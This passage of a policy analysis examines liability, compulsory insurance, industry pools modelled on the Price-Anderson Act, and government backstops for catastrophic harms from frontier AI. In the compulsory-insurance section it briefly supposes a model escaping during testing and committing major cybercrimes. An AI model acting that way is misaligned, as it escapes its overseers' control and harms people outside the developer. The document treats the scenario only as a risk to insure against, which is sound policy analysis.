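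Studies of pollution support the basic model. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that the wish to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small US corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could similarly try to escape liability by putting its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary, although courts sometimes hold parent companies responsible.

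### How much depends on the $20 billion threshold

By December 2025 Trout had concluded that the largest AI companies are not judgment-proof for losses of $20 billion, meaning they have enough money to pay damages of that size. Company finances in late 2026 strengthen that conclusion. Anthropic has about ten times that amount, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $100 billion in 2024. But insurers will cover roughly $20 billion at most, and a catastrophe can cause much larger losses. The table shows how much society and companies of different sizes gain when the chance of a harm falls by 0.1 percentage points.

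| Size of the harm | Value to society | Value to a company with $20 billion | Value to a company with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $20 million | $200 million |

A company with $200 billion has the right incentive to prevent a $20 billion accident, but only 40% of the right incentive for a $500 billion disaster and 4% for a $5 trillion one. Trout's finding therefore holds for accidents that insurers could cover but not for the worst ones. It also does not extend to smaller developers, since a start-up with $500 million would value the same precaution against a $20 billion accident at only $500,000.

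Trout argues that other distortions matter more for the largest companies. They are competing for market share, and a company that slows down to test a model may permanently lose customers. Safety research is expensive upfront, and rivals can use much of what it finds. A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each company considers only its own share of that damage. Young, venture-funded companies also tend to have overconfident founders.

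These distortions apply even to a company that could pay every claim. They are harder to measure than a shortage of assets, and Trout does not try to estimate how much insurance could correct them. But the table does show that judgment-proofness remains a large distortion for disasters in the hundreds of billions, even at the richest start-up in history.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

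Some catastrophes would cause more harm than a developer could ever pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that courts should therefore award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer took an uninsurable risk. If an AI system helped a criminal release a pathogen, and the outbreak killed a few people before doctors contained it, the developer would pay for those deaths and for the risk that the outbreak would become a pandemic.

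Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion, and that the same danger has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first. The award after the smaller accident would have to be $10 billion for the developer's expected payment to equal the expected catastrophic harm. Weil would set higher awards where the precautions that prevent the smaller accident would also do the most to prevent the catastrophe.

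The proposal gives developers a reason to act before a disaster without requiring lawmakers to specify the right precautions. But it works only if smaller accidents come first. The rarer they are, the larger each award must be. If the chance of a smaller accident were 0.1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer would again be unable to pay.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that probability would produce a tenfold error in the punitive award. Trout, who favours charging developers in advance through a public indemnity scheme, argued in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that such fees would give them a clearer signal of which risks to reduce. Setting a fee also requires estimating the probability, but regulators could revise the fee every year, whereas a court might impose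 a punitive award years after the decision that led to it.

US constitutional law is another obstacle to the punitive awards Weil proposes. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive awards to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's awards would reflect a danger to the whole public, so defendants would have strong grounds to challenge them.

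Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance, which addresses the objection that developers could not pay. Insurers would then have to consider the awards when setting premiums. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, does not allow insurance to pay punitive damages, so the combination would require a change in state law as well as enough insurance capacity.

### Compulsory insurance

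Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because much of it would cover damages they could never be made to pay themselves. The legal scholar Kyle Logue examined remedies for this problem in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*. The standard remedy is compulsory insurance, which turns a remote loss the company could escape through bankruptcy into a premium it must pay every year. If the insurer can see how careful the company is and adjusts the premium accordingly, the company can save money by being more careful.

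For the start-up with $500 million, a precaution that was worth $500,000 would now cut expected claims by $20 million a year, and an accurate premium would fall by the same amount. Judson Boomhower found a similar effect among Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). After the state made it harder for producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy, small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and their production fell, but most of the state's oil production was unaffected. The evidence is therefore strongest for small companies, while most proposals for AI focus on the largest.

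Requiring a developer with $200 billion to buy $20 billion of cover does not solve the judgment-proof problem. The company could already pay losses of that size, and the insurer pays nothing towards the part of a loss above the limit. Insurance could also make the company less careful. Without cover, it would save an expected $20 million by cutting the chance of a $20 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. With cover, it would gain only from a lower premium and from any reduction in its expected uninsured losses. The insurer would not lower the premium if it could not tell whether the company had taken the precaution.

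The case for insuring the largest developers therefore depends on insurers correcting the other distortions. An insurer that covers several developers benefits when safety research reduces claims at all of them, so it has more reason to fund that research than any one developer does. US car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. A yearly premium also bills optimistic managers for a danger they might otherwise ignore. Premiums would do less to curb the race for market share, especially if foreign competitors did not have to buy cover.

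Trout thinks whether an insurance requirement helped would depend on its design. He rejects a broad requirement with low limits, which would mostly cover routine accidents. Insurers can add little there because customers already punish companies for unreliable products. They can add more where a catastrophe hurts people who aren't the company's customers, for example if a model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. He therefore recommends requiring high limits for catastrophic risks only.

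Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. Premiums paid to a captive stay within the same corporate group, and no outsider has money at stake. Trout prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, similarly expects a mutual to enforce safety standards among its members. Both work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though Trout completed his research before joining and without its funding.

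A requirement to buy cover that nobody sells would amount to a ban. If lawmakers required $20 billion of cover from a company that could find only $300 million, insurers would in effect decide whether it could operate. Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Economic models differ on whether insurance or asset requirements work better, partly because the answer depends on whether a company has more control over the probability of an accident or over the accident's size. The richest developers would already meet a $20 billion asset requirement.

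### Whether insurers would make AI safer

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would play the role these proposals assign them. They point to cyber insurance, which many people had expected to improve companies' security. CSIS makes the same criticism of that market, which matured without developing a way to verify customers' security. Underwriters could therefore price risk but do little to reduce it.

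Part of the difficulty was that cyber insurers lacked reliable records of losses, and a proper inspection can require intrusive access to a company's internal systems, according to EconoFact, a site that publishes analysis by economists. Competition made this worse, because an insurer that demands an expensive inspection may lose the customer to one that accepts a questionnaire.

Cyber insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods describe how insurers steered customers to lawyers after a breach. To keep evidence out of later lawsuits, the lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong or recommending improvements. This reduced the customer's liability, and therefore what the insurer had to pay, without making the next breach less likely. An AI insurer might have the same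 motive to keep a near miss secret.

Cyber insurers became stricter after the losses of 2020 and 2021, and many began to require basic protections such as a second proof of identity at login. But they improved slowly and after large losses, which would be a poor way to manage a risk whose first large loss could be a catastrophe.

Insuring frontier AI would differ from cyber insurance in ways that could help an insurer monitor its customers. A specialist insurer would have only a handful of customers, so it could examine each one closely, and without competitors it would not lose business by insisting on inspections. If cover were compulsory, a developer could not refuse inspection and carry on uninsured. But the insurer would still have to learn which safeguards prevent catastrophes, and cyber insurers struggled to learn which safeguards work even with thousands of breaches to study. It would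 also depend heavily on each customer. If three developers paid all its premiums, refusing to cover one could cost it a third of its income.

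## Industry pools and government backstops

In the 1950s, insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own, and electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could expose them to unlimited liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which is the usual model for proposals to insure AI catastrophes.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

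The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), victims of an accident would be able to draw on the following money:

1. Private insurance of $500 million for each reactor site. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this cover for an average of about $1.5 million a year per site.
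2. Retrospective premiums, which operators owe only after a large loss. If damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this raises about $15 billion.
3. A surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two amounts.

The total is a little over $16 billion, but the act (42 U.S.C. § 2210) limits what operators pay in any one year, so collecting the full retrospective premium would take more than six years. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, which operators repay with interest. It can also guarantee the payments of an operator that runs short of money and take a claim on the plant as security.

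The act channels claims to the operator's cover. If a faulty valve causes an accident, that cover pays the victims even if the valve's manufacturer was to blame, so suppliers do not need their own nuclear insurance. After a severe release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers therefore know exactly which policies would pay after a nuclear accident, but they do not know this for harm caused by AI.

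The best-known test of the Price-Anderson Act was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the private cover then available, so other operators paid nothing. Insurers have paid modest losses quickly under the Act, but no accident has tested its retrospective premiums.

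### Who pays above the cap

For a large commercial reactor, the statute caps everyone's combined liability for one accident at the roughly $16 billion described above. If losses exceed that, Congress must review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public in full. It could spend public money or impose a further levy on the nuclear industry, but it has not committed any sum in advance. This is a weaker commitment than the third layer of government coverage that Trout and colleagues describe, or the government backstop that CSIS places behind the operators.

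The description fitted the original act better, because in 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million of federal money above private cover. That promise now applies only to licensees required to carry less than $560 million of cover, which excludes every large commercial reactor. Department of Energy contractors have a separate federal indemnity of $10 billion, before adjustment for inflation.

Lawmakers who copied the current rules for commercial reactors for AI would limit what developers owe without guaranteeing victims anything above the limit. A government backstop would have to include that guarantee.

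### Versions for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable, so patients harmed by a hospital's AI system could not sue the hospital. Insurers could then commit more capital to insuring developers, because they would not have to hold some back for claims against thousands of other companies.

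Exclusive liability gives the hospital less reason to use the system carefully. Trout replies that users can do less to prevent accidents as AI systems become more autonomous. A law could also let the developer recover money from a careless hospital after paying the victims.

Trout's third element, a cap on liability, has become harder to design. He argued that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay, so lawmakers could set a cap well above developers' means and require insurance. He also thought that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. Anthropic now has about $200 billion in cash, so a cap well above its means would exceed the level beyond which Trout expected no further safety benefit, and insurers could cover only a small part of it.

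In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose adding a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. Private insurers, the mutual and investors would bear the first losses, and the government would cover the excess. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer responsible, the other developers could owe part of the remaining damages.

The proposed mutual is modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures reactor owners against damage at their own sites. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes the institute's influence partly to insurance,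 but also to peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and a constant threat of regulation. AI developers may cooperate less readily because they compete for the same customers, whereas many nuclear utilities have served separate regions.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop but delay it until an incident database shows how large it should be. Federal money would supplement, not replace, the industry's own. CSIS argues that if AI turns out to be insurable, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a guarantee can cause harm before it pays anything, because developers and insurers who expect public help have less reason to avoid very large risks.

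The CSIS research was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private organisations to verify AI systems, and CSIS recommends licensing such organisations. A Fathom staff member also co-wrote the July report, which CSIS draws on for its backstop. The two proposals are therefore less independent of each other than they appear.

### A $50 billion loss

CSIS describes the July proposal as combining roughly $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues say the proportions of their tower are illustrative. The table assumes a $20 billion pool that five developers fund equally through retrospective premiums.

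| Total loss | Private insurance pays | The pool pays | Each developer owes | Left to the state or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | $29.5 billion |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | $479.5 billion |

The pool would easily cover a $5 billion loss, but 59% of a $50 billion loss would fall on the state or the victims. The pool is also fragile because it has so few members. One AI developer failing to pay would remove 20% of the pool, compared with about 1% of the nuclear pool when an owner fails to pay for one reactor. The developer that caused the disaster is the most likely to fail to pay. If it did, the other four would owe $5 billion each, or victims would receive $4 billion less.

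If liability stopped at the top of the pool, as it does for reactors, the richest developers would have less reason to be careful than they do now. A precaution that cuts the chance of the $50 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points saves society an expected $50 million. A developer with $200 billion would gain that full amount under ordinary strict liability, because it could be made to pay for the whole loss. Under the capped scheme, it would gain about $4 million, from its own share of the pool. The other four developers would each gain the same amount, which gives them a reason to police it, but the five together would gain only $20 million.

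The cap could hurt victims too, since they might otherwise collect the entire $50 billion from that developer. The pool would help them mainly when a much poorer company caused the harm. Lawmakers could keep this benefit by letting the pool recover its payments from a developer that can afford them and leaving that developer liable for the rest.

### Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe

A nuclear accident normally happens at one licensed site whose operator is known to regulators, while an AI failure could spread across thousands of users in many places. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice through the software of 4,000 clinics for six weeks, causing $1 million of harm at each. The developers' pool starts to pay at $500 million, so it would cover part of the $4 billion loss if the law treats the harm as one event, but none of it if the law treats each clinic as a separate event.

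Another difficulty is that a foreign developer, or somebody who has altered a freely downloadable model, could cause an AI catastrophe without ever having contributed to an AI pool. Every US reactor operator, by contrast, needs a licence and so has to join the nuclear pool.

CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance a category of foundation-model failure, a minimum total loss and an official to certify the event. This could leave out one of the worst cases. If terrorists designed a pathogen with a model that worked as intended, insurers could argue that no model had failed. Trout's criteria could avoid this gap because they can also refer to the type of threat, such as biological weapons, or to the target, such as critical infrastructure. But a broader definition would create more borderline cases, such as a blackout caused by several faulty lines of code, one of them written by an AI system.

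Merck's dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya malware shows how long an unclear trigger can delay payment. An appeals court sided with Merck on the war exclusion in 2023, but the case ended only in 2024, more than six years after the attack. Such a wait would be harder on an injured person than on a large company. CSIS warns that similar litigation could take up the first decade of an AI backstop.

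### Terrorism insurance

Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government supports insurers, not the industry whose activities create the danger. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, but customers need not buy it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). If the treasury secretary certifies an attack and losses pass a threshold, the Treasury pays part of them, while insurers bear a deductible and a share of losses above it. No certified attack has triggered the programme (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026).

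The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate voted for the same extension in September but passed a different version of the bill. The House bill would double the minimum loss for certifying an attack to $10 million starting in 2029, according to a committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). House leaders scheduled another vote for the week of December 7, according to Newsroom America.

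Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They contrast it with Price-Anderson, which has earned the government a modest net revenue. That revenue is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because a guarantee against rare disasters earns money almost every year until one happens. The cap on liability is also a subsidy of a kind, since operators do not have to pay for the worst accidents. The government based its nuclear indemnity fees on a plant's maximum power output, so the fees cannot have encouraged operators to run their plants more safely, as Trout pointed out in 2024.

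Britain's version, Pool Re, was set up in 1993 after reinsurers withdrew from the terrorism market. Its member insurers pay premiums into a fund in advance of large losses, and the Treasury lends to it only if the fund runs out. In 2018 Pool Re began to cover physical damage from cyberterrorism, and the US programme can also cover cyberattacks that the treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. CSIS takes this as a precedent for extending a backstop to digital risks. But both schemes cover only terrorism, so neither would pay for losses from a faulty model update.

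Supporters of a backstop argue that governments already provide one informally, because they cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If a government agrees terms beforehand, it can at least charge for its help and demand security measures in return. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could run.

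Government backstops tend to outlast their original deadlines. Price-Anderson at first covered reactors licensed before August 1967, and Congress has since extended it to 2065. Congress has also renewed the terrorism insurance programme four times. Trout recommends an expiry date for public AI indemnities, but this record suggests lawmakers would probably keep postponing it.

### Catastrophe bonds

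A catastrophe bond pays investors interest, but they lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Because investors hand over the full sum at the start, the money is available when victims need it, whereas a developer might be unable to pay a retrospective premium. Catastrophe bonds are expensive, however. If investors wanted 5 percentage points more interest than on safe bonds, $20 billion of cover would cost the five developers a combined $1 billion a year, even if no disaster happened. In cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

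Some researchers hope that the price of AI catastrophe bonds would show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues are sceptical, because developers know far more than investors do, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond. Investors usually like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market, but AI bonds would lack this advantage. The leading AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so investors who lost money on an AI bond would probably lose money on their shares too.

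### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a public indemnity scheme for disasters too large to insure. Developers that train models above a certain size would have to join and pay the government a fee for each training run. The government would cover the damage if a disaster followed.

A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts would supply its probability. If the experts gave a training run a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected damage would be $100 million, and the fee could be set at that amount.

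The experts would include the developers, who know their own models best but want low fees. Trout would therefore reward answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The main part of the score compares the two:

score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

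If 30% of respondents choose "1 in 10,000" when the average prediction was 20%, that answer gets a positive score, log(1.5). If only 10% choose it, the score is negative, log(0.5). People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer is more likely than a dishonest one to be chosen more often than predicted. As further safeguards, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, ensuring that independent experts far outnumber developers, and fining respondents for collusion.

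The scoring method rewards experts for honest estimates, but those estimates can all be wrong. An error as large as the gap between the official and the insurers' estimates of nuclear accidents, a factor of 50, would cut a $100 million fee to $2 million. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. On its own, that would repeat the flaw he found in nuclear fees, because developers could save money only by training smaller models. The fee also has to reflect each developer's safeguards, so the survey would have to cover them.

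Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (4 × √1,000,000)², or $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This would encourage developers to pay for research that benefits all of them. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

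No insurance scheme can compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to be paid. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against such risks too, so the fee could work only as a tax that discourages dangerous training runs. At $5 million per death, the loss of 8 billion people comes to $40 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a fee of $40 billion. At 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $4 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban, which a government could impose without first agreeing on a price.
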